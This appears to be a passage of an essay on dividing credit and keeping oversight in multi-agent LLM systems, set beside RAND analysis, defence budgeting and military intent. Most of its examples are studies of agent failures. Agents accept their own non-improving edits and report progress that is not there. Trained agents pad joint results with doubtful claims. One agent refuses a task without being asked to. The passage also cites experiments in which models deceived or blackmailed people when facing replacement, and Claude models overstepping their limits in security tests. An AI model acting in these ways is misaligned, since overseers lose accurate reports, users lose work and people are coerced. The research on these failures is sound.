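*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested several such rules on groups of language-model agents. The agents searched collections of software documentation, each with 20 planted contradictions, and the group's answer was a combined list of the contradictions its members claimed to have found. In one of the paper's examples of how the rules divide credit, there are four real contradictions, and each correct claim adds 0.25 to the score while each wrong one subtracts 0.0625. The difference rewards are calculated from these numbers.

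| Member's claims | Own success | Team reward | Difference reward | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| One right, which the first member also found, and one wrong | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Three wrong | −0.19 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what a member adds over every order in which the members could have joined the group, so two members who find the same thing share the credit. The difference reward gives neither any credit for it, because the other's report would have been enough. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a general failure of methods that remove one agent at a time. If every agent has an identical copy, no agent appears to contribute.

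Because the Shapley rule shares credit, it isn't faithful in the strict sense. It gives the second member 0.06, although the group would have scored 0.06 more without that member. The rule still penalizes the member for the wrong claim, but it also gives them half the value of a finding they only repeated.

He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for 40 steps with each rule. Their Shapley-based reward also included a share of the team's result and passed some credit to members whose messages others had built on. These are the results for groups of four on new documents, where F1 is a combined score for finding contradictions and avoiding false claims:

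| Reward in training | Contradictions found | Claims that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| Agent's own success | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Team reward | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Shapley-based credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% |

The agent trained on its own success more than doubled its F1 score when working alone, but groups of these agents did worse than groups of untrained ones. He and colleagues attribute this to doubtful claims. An extra claim raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so an agent scoring 10 per cent gains from any claim with more than a 5 per cent chance of being right. When four agents all add such claims, their correct claims can overlap while most of their errors add up.

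The team reward barely improved the group's F1, and precision fell. Shapley-based credit improved every measure. In groups of eight, its advantage over no training shrank to 0.6 percentage points (20.1 against 19.5 per cent), while both of the other rewards made the group worse. Even the best groups missed most of the contradictions, and stronger models might respond differently to all of these rewards.

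Experiments that remove one agent at a time have found smaller gains. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in which a "Thinker" reasons about a mathematics problem and a "Solver" then answers it. The Thinker's credit was the pair's result minus the result the Solver got alone. On the benchmark closest to the training problems, this beat a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points with four models. On a set of competition problems, one model's score rose from 42.5 to 52.5 per cent and another's fell from 57.5 to 45. Each figure comes from a single run, so much of the variation may be chance. Li and colleagues could not calculate the Solver's credit in the same way, because without the Solver there is no answer to score, so they gave it a combination of the pair's result and its own. They could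 also have compared it with a standard solver.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to a planner and the workers that carry out its subtasks. A worker's credit is the final result minus the result with that worker's contribution hidden. The method averaged 32.6 on four sets of research questions, compared with 30.8 for the best system with only a shared reward, and the share of workers that did harm fell from 5.5 to 4.4 per cent. The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. A planner that sends out one helpful worker and one harmful one therefore gets the same credit as if the harmful worker had had no effect, and only the shared reward for the final answer can correct this.

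### The cost of computing credit

Difference rewards for *n* agents require the result with all agents present and *n* more results, each with one agent missing. Exact Shapley values require a result for every subset of the agents, which means 16 results for four agents, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for 20. *Who Deserves the Reward?* calls the exact calculation intractable for its system and approximates it by removing one worker at a time.

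The computation needed for each result depends on the task. He and colleagues could score any subset of agents with almost no extra computation by combining lists of claims the agents had already made. This shortcut ignores what the other agents would have done without the missing agent's messages, which is presumably why they also passed credit along citations. Finding out what the others would have done requires running them again. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) does this for one kind of decision, replaying the complete exchange with and without an agent's request for information. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one method that gives credit to individual messages by removing or replacing them, and the computation that method needs grows with the length of the run and the number of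 messages.

A second method from Li and colleagues takes less computation. The Thinker and the Solver rate themselves and each other, and the ratings adjust a reward that still depends mainly on whether the answer is correct. This method often performed about as well as the other one, though Li and colleagues warn that agents might learn to exploit the ratings. In long tasks, an action's effect may also appear too late for anyone to rate it, a difficulty that *Shapley-Coop* (2025) raises for agents that pay each other for help.

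All these calculations need a trustworthy score for the whole. Li and colleagues had one because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems, and He and colleagues had one because they had planted the contradictions themselves. McKean's machinery firm had no such score for its deliveries, and it could hardly have estimated the profit it would have made without its delivery department. If the firm measured the whole by the number of deliveries, every employee's difference reward would leave out whatever that number left out.

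## Taking the question up a level

Methods that use prices or difference rewards take the measure of overall performance as given. Someone also has to check that measure against the higher objective and be able to change the measure or stop work that no longer serves its purpose. Analysts, budget officials and armies have tried to arrange this, and developers are now trying it with AI agents.

### Bases that would survive an attack

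In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND how to acquire, build and maintain bases abroad most economically. Bruce Smith's *The RAND Corporation* (1966) puts the planned overseas spending at about $1.5 billion for a single year. The Air Force was building its force around the B-47, a bomber that could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back without refuelling. It planned to keep the B-47s at home in peacetime and operate them from overseas bases in a war.

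Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, came to think that cost was the wrong place to start. A base near the Soviet Union shortens the flight to the target, but it also shortens the flight of Soviet aircraft coming to destroy the bombers on the ground. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, therefore considered four distances together: from the bases to the targets, to good entry points into the enemy's defences, to the source of the bases' supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack them. They compared four ways of operating in wartime:

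1. From overseas bases close to the Soviet Union.
2. From overseas bases farther away.
3. From the United States, with refuelling in the air.
4. From the United States, with refuelling on the ground at overseas bases.

The study favoured the fourth option. A bomber that stops only for fuel spends little time where the enemy can easily hit it, and a refuelling stop needs less equipment than a full base, so less is lost if it is destroyed. Refuelling entirely in the air avoided the overseas bases but required so many tankers that the same money bought far fewer bombers. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) reports the team's estimate that 120 Soviet bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47s at overseas bases.

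*Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (Wohlstetter, 1958), a lecture for Air Force officers, uses invented figures to show how the ranking of two forces can reverse. If the United States strikes first, a force based overseas destroys three quarters of the Soviet bombers, and a force based at home destroys one quarter. If the Soviet Union strikes first, it destroys three quarters of the overseas force, and the rest can barely retaliate. The force based at home does not do much worse than when it strikes first. The purpose of both forces is to deter a Soviet first strike, so the second comparison matters more.

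Wohlstetter drew the general lesson that "one man's means is another man's objective." The Air Force had told contractors to place the buildings on its American bases close together, to save on roads and plumbing. This made sense until an enemy could bomb those bases. The contractors had to treat the instruction as fixed to get on with the job, but Wohlstetter thought the Air Force and its analysts should keep re-examining such requirements. A requirement can also outlive several reasons for it. Planners conceived the B-36 bomber in April 1941 in case Britain fell. By 1943 they wanted it in case the Pacific campaign failed, and after the war in case the United States could not obtain bases abroad.

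The basing study clearly changed the question that headquarters was asking, but the evidence that it determined where the bombers went is weaker. According to RAND's own account, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, had the work sped up in 1952, and the team briefed the headquarters staff and several commands on the results. Smith reports that the Air Force accepted the main recommendations in late 1953 and saved about $1 billion in construction, but the saving is an estimate and his account relies heavily on people who took part. Longer-range bombers and better tankers were also making forward bases less necessary. Kaplan reports that Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, expected to attack before Soviet aircraft took off, so he had less reason to plan for surviving a Soviet attack. From 1957 the Air Force still kept some B-47s on alert overseas.

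### Budgets by mission

Until 1961 the US Army, Navy and Air Force drew up separate budgets under headings such as personnel, procurement and construction. These budgets showed what the Air Force would spend on aircraft, but not what the country would spend on deterring a nuclear attack. As a result, according to Hitch's *Decision-Making for Defense* (1965), the Army stocked supplies for a long war while the Air Force planned for a short one, and the Army counted on transport aircraft that the Air Force treated as a low priority.

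Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense that year, had Hitch regroup the spending by mission. One programme now combined the Air Force's bombers and missiles with the Navy's Polaris missile submarines, and another covered transport by air and sea. Officials projected the forces and costs of each programme several years ahead, including the cost of running a weapon after buying it. McNamara could then ask whether extra submarines or extra land-based missiles would add more to deterrence, a question neither service had much reason to ask.

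The new groups had boundaries too. The programme for "general purpose forces" included most of the Army, much of the Navy and the Air Force's tactical aircraft, and many of these forces could serve several missions. Congress still voted money under the old headings, so officials had to translate every programme back into them.

Enthoven and Smith credit the system with better-balanced forces, but they were judging the work of their own Pentagon office. They also acknowledge that it addressed which forces to buy and had little influence on how commanders used them in Vietnam. The Pentagon has kept a modified version for more than sixty years, which suggests that officials find it usable, but not that it has helped them choose better forces. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing it, partly because it responds too slowly to change.

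The system did not last in civilian agencies. In August 1965, President Johnson ordered most of them to adopt it, and the requirement ended in 1971. A survey of 16 agencies by Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Andrew Rouse, published in 1969, found that most planned and budgeted much as they had before. Allen Schick's *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973) argues that the analysts worked apart from the people who prepared the budget, so their papers seldom affected it. At the Pentagon, McNamara read the analyses and made the decisions. Critics such as Aaron Wildavsky also doubted that a government has objectives definite enough to budget by.

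### Telling subordinates the purpose

Programme budgeting sends information up to the people who know the higher objective. Armies also send information down by telling subordinates the purpose of an order, because an officer on the spot often sees a change before headquarters does. The practice owes much to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Modern armies call the statement of purpose the commander's intent.

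Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge so that a supply column can cross it at noon. In the morning the lieutenant learns that the column has turned towards a ford two miles south, where enemy troops are gathering. Holding the bridge would still complete the task, but it would no longer protect the column. If the lieutenant knows the purpose of the order as well as the task, they can move to the ford and report the change instead of staying at the bridge.

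The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* (1997) treats the intent as more important than the task, because events can make the task obsolete while the intent still applies. It also calls for subordinates to understand the intent of commanders two levels above them. McKean's test was to ask what top executives would choose if they examined the problem, and a statement of intent gives subordinates some of what they need to answer that.

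A written statement may not convey enough. In *Military Review* in 2000, Lawrence Shattuck described an experiment with four US Army battalions. The battalion commanders issued orders that included their intent. Shattuck then changed the situation and asked the company commanders below them what they would do. Their choices matched what the battalion commander wanted in only about 34 per cent of cases. Some of the other choices may have been good, but the battalion commanders could not have relied on their stated intent to produce the actions they wanted.

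### Progress that nobody outside can see

An AI agent can know its purpose and still be wrong about whether its work serves that purpose. Park and Choi tested this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) with an agent that repeatedly edited a website to get more people to sign up. After each edit, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up, based on the size of the page, the length of the text, the number of steps and whether there was a clear button to click. The agent could not reach the simulator, which ran on a separate network.

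The experiment compared three methods of deciding whether to keep an edit. In the first, the agent's claim of improvement was enough. In the second, a stronger model read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was instructed to reject an edit unless there was evidence for it. In the third, the system kept an edit only if the simulated sign-ups rose. Each method had three runs of six edits, starting from about 33 sign-ups.

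| Who accepted the edits | Accepted edits that did not help | Highest sign-ups | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| The simulator | 0%, by definition | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement every time. In one run, its first three edits removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise and other conventional touches, and sign-ups fell to 91. The stronger model accepted 40 per cent of the edits that did not help and rejected 37.5 per cent of those that did. Its reasons were sensible, but it could not tell from the files how these particular visitors would react.

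Park and Choi also gave the agent a task with five visible requirements, such as a form with an email field and exactly three steps. The stronger model made no mistakes on this task, while the agent's own verdicts were still wrong half the time. A second model can therefore be enough when the evidence is in the work itself, but even a stronger one helps only a little when the evidence is elsewhere. The numbers in the table depend on a single agent model and on a simulator in which many popular additions happened to reduce sign-ups.

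The simulator's criterion was also too narrow. When the agent removed the email confirmation step, sign-ups rose and the simulator approved. The stronger model had rejected such an edit because it would let in unverified accounts. That is a good reason if the owner wants real customers, but the experiment counted the rejection as an error.

Park and Choi began this work after watching agents that worked on a real consumer website for six weeks. The agents judged each work cycle by whether it had produced a new analysis, and they accepted all 57 cycles they evaluated while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agents noticed this, but under their rule, noticing it counted as a new analysis. When a separate program began to require outside results, the agents switched from analysis to releasing changes. The case had no comparison group, so it shows only that this can happen.

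### Interrupting an agent at work

Outside results may arrive too late to save a long search. Shen and colleagues instead trained a supervisor, which they call a steering agent, to intervene during the search when a temporary subgoal takes over from the original goal. At each step, the supervisor quickly judges, yes or no, whether intervening would change the result much. If the yes is strong enough, it reasons at length and gives the agent guidance. To train it, the researchers continued partly finished searches with and without an intervention and rewarded guidance that led to better final answers.

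They compared steering with two better-known uses of the same supervising model: making a plan beforehand and checking the answer afterwards. The scores measure, out of 100, how well the agent's answers matched the correct ones on seven sets of questions. The agent scored 42.7 without a supervisor.

| Supervisor's job | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the work beforehand | 43.7 | 45.9 |
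| Check the finished answer | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| Steer during the work | 44.5 | 49.4 |

The trained supervisor intervened less than once per question on average. More frequent intervention raised the gain from 6.7 points to 17.1. Some of that gain may come from the supervisor's own skill at searching, since it was a stronger model than the agent it supervised. All three methods in the table had this advantage, though, so it does not explain why steering did best.

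In a team of five agents, the supervisor lowered the team's score until it was trained. The team scored 42.5 without the supervisor and 41.4 when the untrained supervisor intervened in about a quarter of the turns. When it intervened at every handoff between agents, the score fell to 35.3 and the number of turns per question rose from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the same two arrangements scored 46.4 and 47.8. A supervisor that knows the overall goal can evidently still lack a good rule for deciding when to interrupt.

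### Checkers with different information

Waites divides the work of writing a document between several agents and controls what each can see. A Composer writes the draft. A Corroborator checks the draft's claims against the sources and returns the draft if any lack support. A Critic then judges whether the draft does what the assignment asked. The Critic does not see the sources, because a judge who knows the evidence exists may overlook a draft's failure to present it. The Critic has no tool for opening the sources, so it cannot look at them even if another agent tells it to. A draft passes if the Critic scores it at least 85 out of 100.

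Across 474 projects, the Corroborator flagged 381 of 733 drafts, or 52 per cent, as containing at least one unsupported claim. About 69 per cent of the projects were completed, at an average cost of $0.29. In the 98 projects with full records, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first and last drafts.

One project shows how the checks can expose a problem with the assignment itself. The Composer had to summarise the themes of a literature review, but the source was only a list of search results with titles, authors and short extracts. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. Its third draft listed the papers, which was accurate but scored 28. In the fourth, it refused to invent a summary, though nobody had instructed it to refuse, and offered four other ways to proceed. The Critic gave that draft 85.

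This is weaker evidence than the experiments with the website and the steering agent, because Waites did not compare the system with a single agent or with a version whose Critic could see the sources. The 52 per cent figure depends on the Corroborator being right, and the improvement depends on the Critic's own scores. The system was also helping to write a paper about how organisations make agents reliable, so the Composer may have learned from its sources that refusal would be welcome. A fifth draft, which elaborated on the refusal and called it a success, scored 92, although the user still had no summary.

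### Tracing an action back to the request

A narrower check asks whether each action follows from what the user said. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built one that stops an agent before it changes anything outside, such as by sending money or editing a file. It uses a language model to answer three questions:

1. Does the tool suit the current step? If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money does not.
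2. Do details such as the amount and the recipient come from the request or from earlier results? An amount of $300 would fail.
3. Does the request leave only one reasonable action? If the user says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it, decline it or ask.

The model answers the third question without being given the proposed action, so it can't tailor its answer to justify that action. The researchers compared this check with directly asking a model whether an action was misaligned, and averaged the results over 11 models.

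| Result | Direct question | Three-part check |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a wrong action, vague requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Missed a wrong action, office tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Interrupted a correct run, vague requests | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Interrupted a successful run, office tasks | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The check helped most with vague requests. Unnecessary interruptions also increased on those requests, but this could be chance, since the test had only 34 correct runs. On the office tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed slightly more wrong actions with the check than without it, though this too could be chance.

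Even interrupting 13 per cent of the tasks that are going well can mean many interruptions if mistakes are rare. If 50 of 1,000 office tasks contained a wrong action, then at the rates in the table the check would catch about 41 of them and interrupt about 124 of the other 950. Roughly three in four interruptions would be on tasks that were going well, though the requests behind some of those tasks may have been vague enough to justify a question.

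The check also takes the current step from the agent's own plan. She and colleagues acknowledge that an action can pass because it fits a plan that is itself wrong. In the price service, both programmers' changes followed from their requests, so this kind of check would probably have approved them.

OpenAI has adopted a broader aim in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority that limits this freedom. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications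 within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and is not evidence that they do. OpenAI said that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the previous one and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

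### What a second look costs

Checking single actions is fairly cheap and quick. The three-part check cost about one cent per run, compared with a third of a cent for the direct question, and took 2.9 seconds on a fast commercial model. Getting outside results can take far longer. Park and Choi's simulator returned results at once, but on a real website an agent has to wait for visitors. If 5 per cent of visitors sign up and an edit raises this to 5.5 per cent, a reliable comparison needs about 32,000 visitors for each version, by a common rule of thumb. That would take about two months on a site with 1,000 visitors a day. An agent that makes several edits a day can't wait that long for each one.

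A rule that accepts only measured improvements also blocks useful work whose benefits are not immediate. Park and Choi note that it would reject maintenance, as well as changes that make things worse before making them better. Counting completed subgoals would have ruled out the best first move in the block puzzle for the same reason.

Freedom to depart from a task carries a different risk, since the person using it may misread the situation. Prussian generals had wide freedom to act on their own judgement, and in August 1870 one of them, Georg von Kameke, attacked French troops on the heights at Spicheren because he mistook them for a rearguard. They were a whole corps (Michael Howard, *The Franco-Prussian War*, 1961). Other Prussian commanders used the same freedom to march to Kameke's aid, and the French withdrew. But the Prussians had nearly 5,000 casualties, and the battle upset their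 high command's plan to trap the French army.

An AI agent can misread its limits in the same way, as Claude models did in the 2026 security tests. A developer can let an agent question its task without letting it decide which limits apply. For example, the agent might propose a different task and wait for approval before doing anything it can't undo. The check by She and colleagues similarly lets the agent look things up freely and examines only actions that change something outside the agent.

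## Whether there is a fixed higher objective to be faithful to

An agent that is free to question its task still needs something to judge the task by. In his papers of the 1950s, Hitch answered that a lower-level criterion should be consistent with the objective above it. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The organisation or user has a higher objective.
2. Someone knows it well enough to compare options by it.
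3. That person can trace how choices lower down affect it.
4. Whoever sets a lower-level criterion should therefore derive it from the objective.

The conclusion is hard to dispute if the premises hold, but each premise has had serious critics. Economists keep decisions at different levels consistent by making each scarce resource equally valuable in all its uses. Majone (1981) pointed out in *The Genesis of Applied Systems Analysis* that this method presupposes a fully informed central decision-maker.

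### Organisations without a single objective

In the 1950s Edward Banfield and Martin Meyerson studied how the Chicago Housing Authority made its decisions. It was one of the best-run agencies of its kind in the United States, and they expected it to compare its options and choose the best. *Ends and Means in Planning* (Banfield, 1959) reports that it considered large slum-clearance projects but no major alternative, such as rent subsidies or small developments for sale. Congress, the Illinois legislature and the city council had each made decisions that pointed towards large projects, without regard to one another.

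The law described the housing authority's purpose in terms too general to use, and its five commissioners each had their own idea of it. The authority wanted to build as many homes as possible for people with low incomes and to avoid spreading racial segregation. Suppose one site had room for 1,000 flats in a segregated district, and another had room for 400 where the tenants would be racially mixed. No criterion for choosing between them could be faithful to the authority's objective, because the authority had never decided how many flats it would give up for a less segregated city. Banfield thought trying to write down its aims on race would have destroyed the authority.

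Herbert Simon observed in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) that a decision usually has to meet a set of requirements, and he thought it more accurate to call the whole set the goal than any one requirement. This fits the way the authority chose sites. A site had to be big enough and its ground had to support tall buildings. After that, the local alderman's support mattered most. A lower-level criterion can be faithful to such a set by accepting only sites that meet every requirement. But people most want a higher objective to appeal to when no site meets them all, and the set doesn't determine which requirement to relax.

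Even so, an objective that can't rank every option may still rule some out. Banfield mentions a man who burned down his house to get the rats out of the cellar. The man had presumably never listed keeping the house among his aims, but we can see his mistake without a complete ranking of them. Banfield called ends like keeping the house "contextual ends", which people aren't actively seeking but can't give up without loss. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. There may be no single quantity to maximise, but the objective is usually definite enough to show that some criteria are bad.

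### Working out the objective during the study

Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, argued, much as Wohlstetter had, that means and ends do not differ in kind. An analyst who moves up from means to ends never reaches a level where someone supplies a finished objective. Hitch thought analysts often could not help with low-level problems unless they also worked on the higher ones, and he warned them not to hope that some authority would settle those for them. His argument weakens McKean's test, which relies on what top executives would choose.

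Quade (1981), in *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives*, went further and considered a vague initial objective an advantage, because a precise one would probably be badly thought out. A client might ask where to put a new medical centre when the real aim is to improve health care, which several small clinics might do better. Quade also borrowed an example from Wohlstetter about a city that wants both to reduce traffic offences and to catch as many offenders as it can. Hidden police cars catch more speeders, while visible ones discourage speeding. The city may not notice that it has two objectives until someone works out what each kind of patrol would achieve.

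In Quade and Boucher, Attaway applies the same idea to criteria and advises letting a study's results influence the final choice of criterion. Suppose a ministry budgets $30 million for research on a more economical aircraft engine, and the study finds that this would cut fuel use by 4 per cent, while $33 million would cut it by 12 per cent. A ministry willing to spend $30 million would probably want to spend the extra $3 million, so holding it to the original budget would not help anyone.

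The danger is that people will pick whichever criterion favours the option they already wanted. If the ministry's favourite engine turns out to burn too much fuel and the ministry then decides that noise matters most, the results have again influenced the criterion. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the ministry would have made the same change if it had helped a rival engine. The larger budget passes this test because it would be a bargain whoever built the engine.

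### Agreeing on a step without agreeing on the end

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, denied that people need to settle their objectives. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he described officials who compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one. They choose values and policies together, because they often learn how much they value something only when they must give up something else for it. They also judge a policy by whether people agree on it. In Lindblom's example, liberals in the United States supported extending old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to reduce union demands for private pensions. A debate about the measure's ultimate purpose could only have divided them.

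Aaron Wildavsky made a similar case about budgets in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), arguing that it is much easier to agree on a small increase or cut than to compare one programme's worth with that of all the others. He therefore expected programme budgeting, which grouped spending by purpose, to create conflict that the old budget headings avoided. He also thought it shifted power towards the centre.

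*What is a Rational Choice* replies that the first drawback isn't specific to talk of goals, because any method that examines what public spending achieves, as well as what it costs, will give people more to disagree about. Charles Schultze, President Johnson's former budget director, accepted much of Lindblom's picture of politics in *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending* (1968). But he argued that the bargaining goes better if someone involved argues for efficiency and shows what each option would achieve.

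Small steps also work only under certain conditions. Whitehead (1967), in *Uses and Limitations of Systems Analysis*, observed that an organisation can proceed by small steps if its surroundings change slowly, because it can see the effect of each step before taking the next. When conditions change faster than it can learn from experience, it needs some analysis of where it is going. Small steps can also leave people stuck where only a large change would help. For example, two programmers who both store records as lists can't reach the better format through small agreed improvements. For an AI agent that works on a familiar program and gets quick feedback, Lindblom's method may work quite well, and it requires much less from the user than a full statement of aims.

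### Effects that nobody can trace

Hitch's own complaint about wartime convoys shows how hard it is to satisfy the third premise. As Majone recounts, analysts favoured larger convoys because they improved the ratio of enemy losses to Allied losses. Hitch objected that this ignored crowded ports, slower ships, longer turnaround times and the enemy's freedom to redirect its effort.

Some invented figures show how far the tracing has to go. A ship can make ten crossings a year in small convoys, with a 10 per cent chance of being sunk on each, but only eight in large convoys, with a 5 per cent chance. If shipyards replace every lost ship at once, small convoys deliver an average of 9 cargoes a year per ship and large ones 7.6. If nobody replaces the lost ships, small convoys deliver about 5.9 and large ones 6.4. The better convoy size therefore depends on whether shipyards replace the losses,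 which an analyst studying submarines might overlook.

A less demanding approach is to start from a situation that people already find acceptable. Quade describes a study of fire stations in Wilmington, Delaware. The purpose of a fire department is to limit deaths, injuries and damage, but firefighters had little information about how the location of stations affected these. The analysts instead used travel time to individual places, average travel time in each area, and the workload of each fire company. Since the city was satisfied with its existing protection, they could look for arrangements that kept these measures acceptable and perhaps saved money, without calculating how travel time affected the number of deaths. This is reasonable as long as the city is only moving its stations, but travel time would not help it decide whether to spend the money on sprinklers.

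### Analysis in the budget fights

The argument also leaves out who derives the criteria and what that person stands to gain. The Pentagon spent about $176 million on studies and analysis in the 1974 fiscal year. Stockfisch (1976) concluded in *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management* that much of this work had become a tool of advocacy. The services competed for money while also supplying the technical information their superiors used to allocate it. Few computer models of combat had been checked against real trials, so rival studies could reach opposite conclusions and look equally objective. Stockfisch mainly blamed the officials who wanted such studies, since analysts produce what their customers demand.

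Whitehead's evidence suggests that the manipulation was less deliberate than this sounds. He followed two decisions, one on whether a new aircraft carrier should be nuclear-powered and the other on whether to ask Congress for a fleet of fast supply ships. He had expected the participants to use analysis for well-defined purposes of their own, but in both cases they were more tentative and often unsure how to proceed.

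Stockfisch wanted more field trials. He also wanted each service to get larger sums, with a firm limit on the total and more freedom in how to spend it. A service that can't win more money by exaggerating has a better reason to find out what works. But it still has little reason to consider what its choices cost the other services, which was the fault that programme budgeting was supposed to correct.

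### Rivals or teammates

Lessons about rivalry among officials might not apply to subagents. Officials have careers, and their departments have budgets to defend. A subagent may exist for two minutes, own nothing and be a copy of the model that gave it the job.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues for analyzing systems of several AI agents the way economists analyze delegation. A principal delegates work to an agent who knows things the principal does not and may want something different. The agent may slack or cheat once at work (moral hazard), or hide what kind of agent it is to get the job (adverse selection). In the paper's example, a mine owner can't see whether a miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and otherwise the find is worth $500. With a fixed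 wage, the miner takes it easy and the owner can expect $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a $2,000 find, working hard raises the miner's expected pay by about $33. If that is enough to persuade the miner to work hard, the owner can expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

Rauba and colleagues make a strong case that subagents hold private information. An orchestrator can't fit everything its subagents have read into its own context window, can't interpret their internal calculations, and may see little of their reasoning. If it could easily check everything, there would be little point in delegating. The case that subagents' goals conflict with the orchestrator's is weaker. It relies mostly on experiments in which models deceived or blackmailed people, often because they faced replacement. The experimenters designed those scenarios to create a conflict, and the principal was a human, not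 an orchestrator. Rauba and colleagues present deception between an orchestrator and its subagents as a possibility to prepare for. They also leave open what a contract with a model would be, and a bonus would not benefit a subagent that stops running after two minutes.

The alternative is to see the agents as a team that shares an aim but has only partial information. Such a team can fail even when each agent is doing the best it can given what the others do. Several experiments described earlier fit this view. When Xia and colleagues' agents broke each other's code, a short, accurate message usually prevented the failure without any change to the agents' objectives. If supplying the missing information ends a failure, the agents probably already shared an aim.

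But copies of one model don't necessarily share an aim. He and colleagues trained each agent on its own success, and groups of these agents filled their joint list with doubtful claims. Their training had an effect similar to that of officials' careers. A developer therefore can't choose between the two views just by checking whether the agents run on the same model. Copies are also likely to misread things in the same way, so one copy's approval of another's work probably means less than a second official's would.

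### Agents that choose their own roles

If agents are a team, they may not need a manager. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of organising agents across more than 20,000 runs, eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. A pilot tested four arrangements of eight GPT-4.1-mini agents on the same complex planning tasks, with possible scores from 0.25 to 1.

| Arrangement | How the agents get their roles | Score |
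|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles and the others work in parallel | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order, see all the finished work so far and choose their own roles | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All announce the roles they intend to take, then decide | 0.510 |
| Shared | All choose at once, knowing only the roles taken in past tasks | 0.503 |

The sequential arrangement also beat the coordinator with 16 agents on three stronger models, by 12 to 14 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential arrangement scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767.

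The agents with the most freedom did worst, well below those with a coordinator, although the title suggests that self-organisation won. The best-performing agents chose their own roles, but Dochkina had fixed the order in which they worked. Each could also read what the earlier agents had finished, while the coordinator's agents worked without seeing each other's results. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of choosing a role from the benefit of reading finished work, and a coordinator whose agents worked in turn might have done as well. The sequential arrangement is also slower, since each agent has to wait for the one before.

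Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from autonomy. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when agents chose their own roles than when roles were fixed, while the open model GLM-5 did almost 10 per cent worse. But GLM-5 was also one of the three models that did better in the sequential arrangement than under a coordinator, so a weaker model can evidently choose roles well if it has enough information.

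Another language model scored each answer for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The tasks were artificial, and nobody carried out the plans. The experiment therefore measured how good the answers looked to a capable reader, which may differ from how well they would have served an organisation.

One set of tasks had no single correct answer because it involved stakeholders with conflicting interests, such as a chief executive, a legal department and a finance director competing over resources. Sonnet's sequential groups scored 0.594 on these tasks, compared with 0.875 on complex tasks without such conflicts. The tasks with conflicts also left out information, so the conflict may not explain the whole drop. The housing authority faced the same kind of conflict, and dividing the roles better would not have resolved it.

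Dochkina proposes that people keep control of an AI organisation's mission and values, approve its standards, and leave the methods to the agents. On this view, people should have more control over a decision the more it concerns why the organisation does something. This is a sensible rough guide, but if Hitch was right about means and ends, there is no clear line between methods and mission. For an agent that wants more sign-ups, removing an email confirmation step is a method, but it also determines whether the owner gets real customers.

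### Asking for stairs in a house

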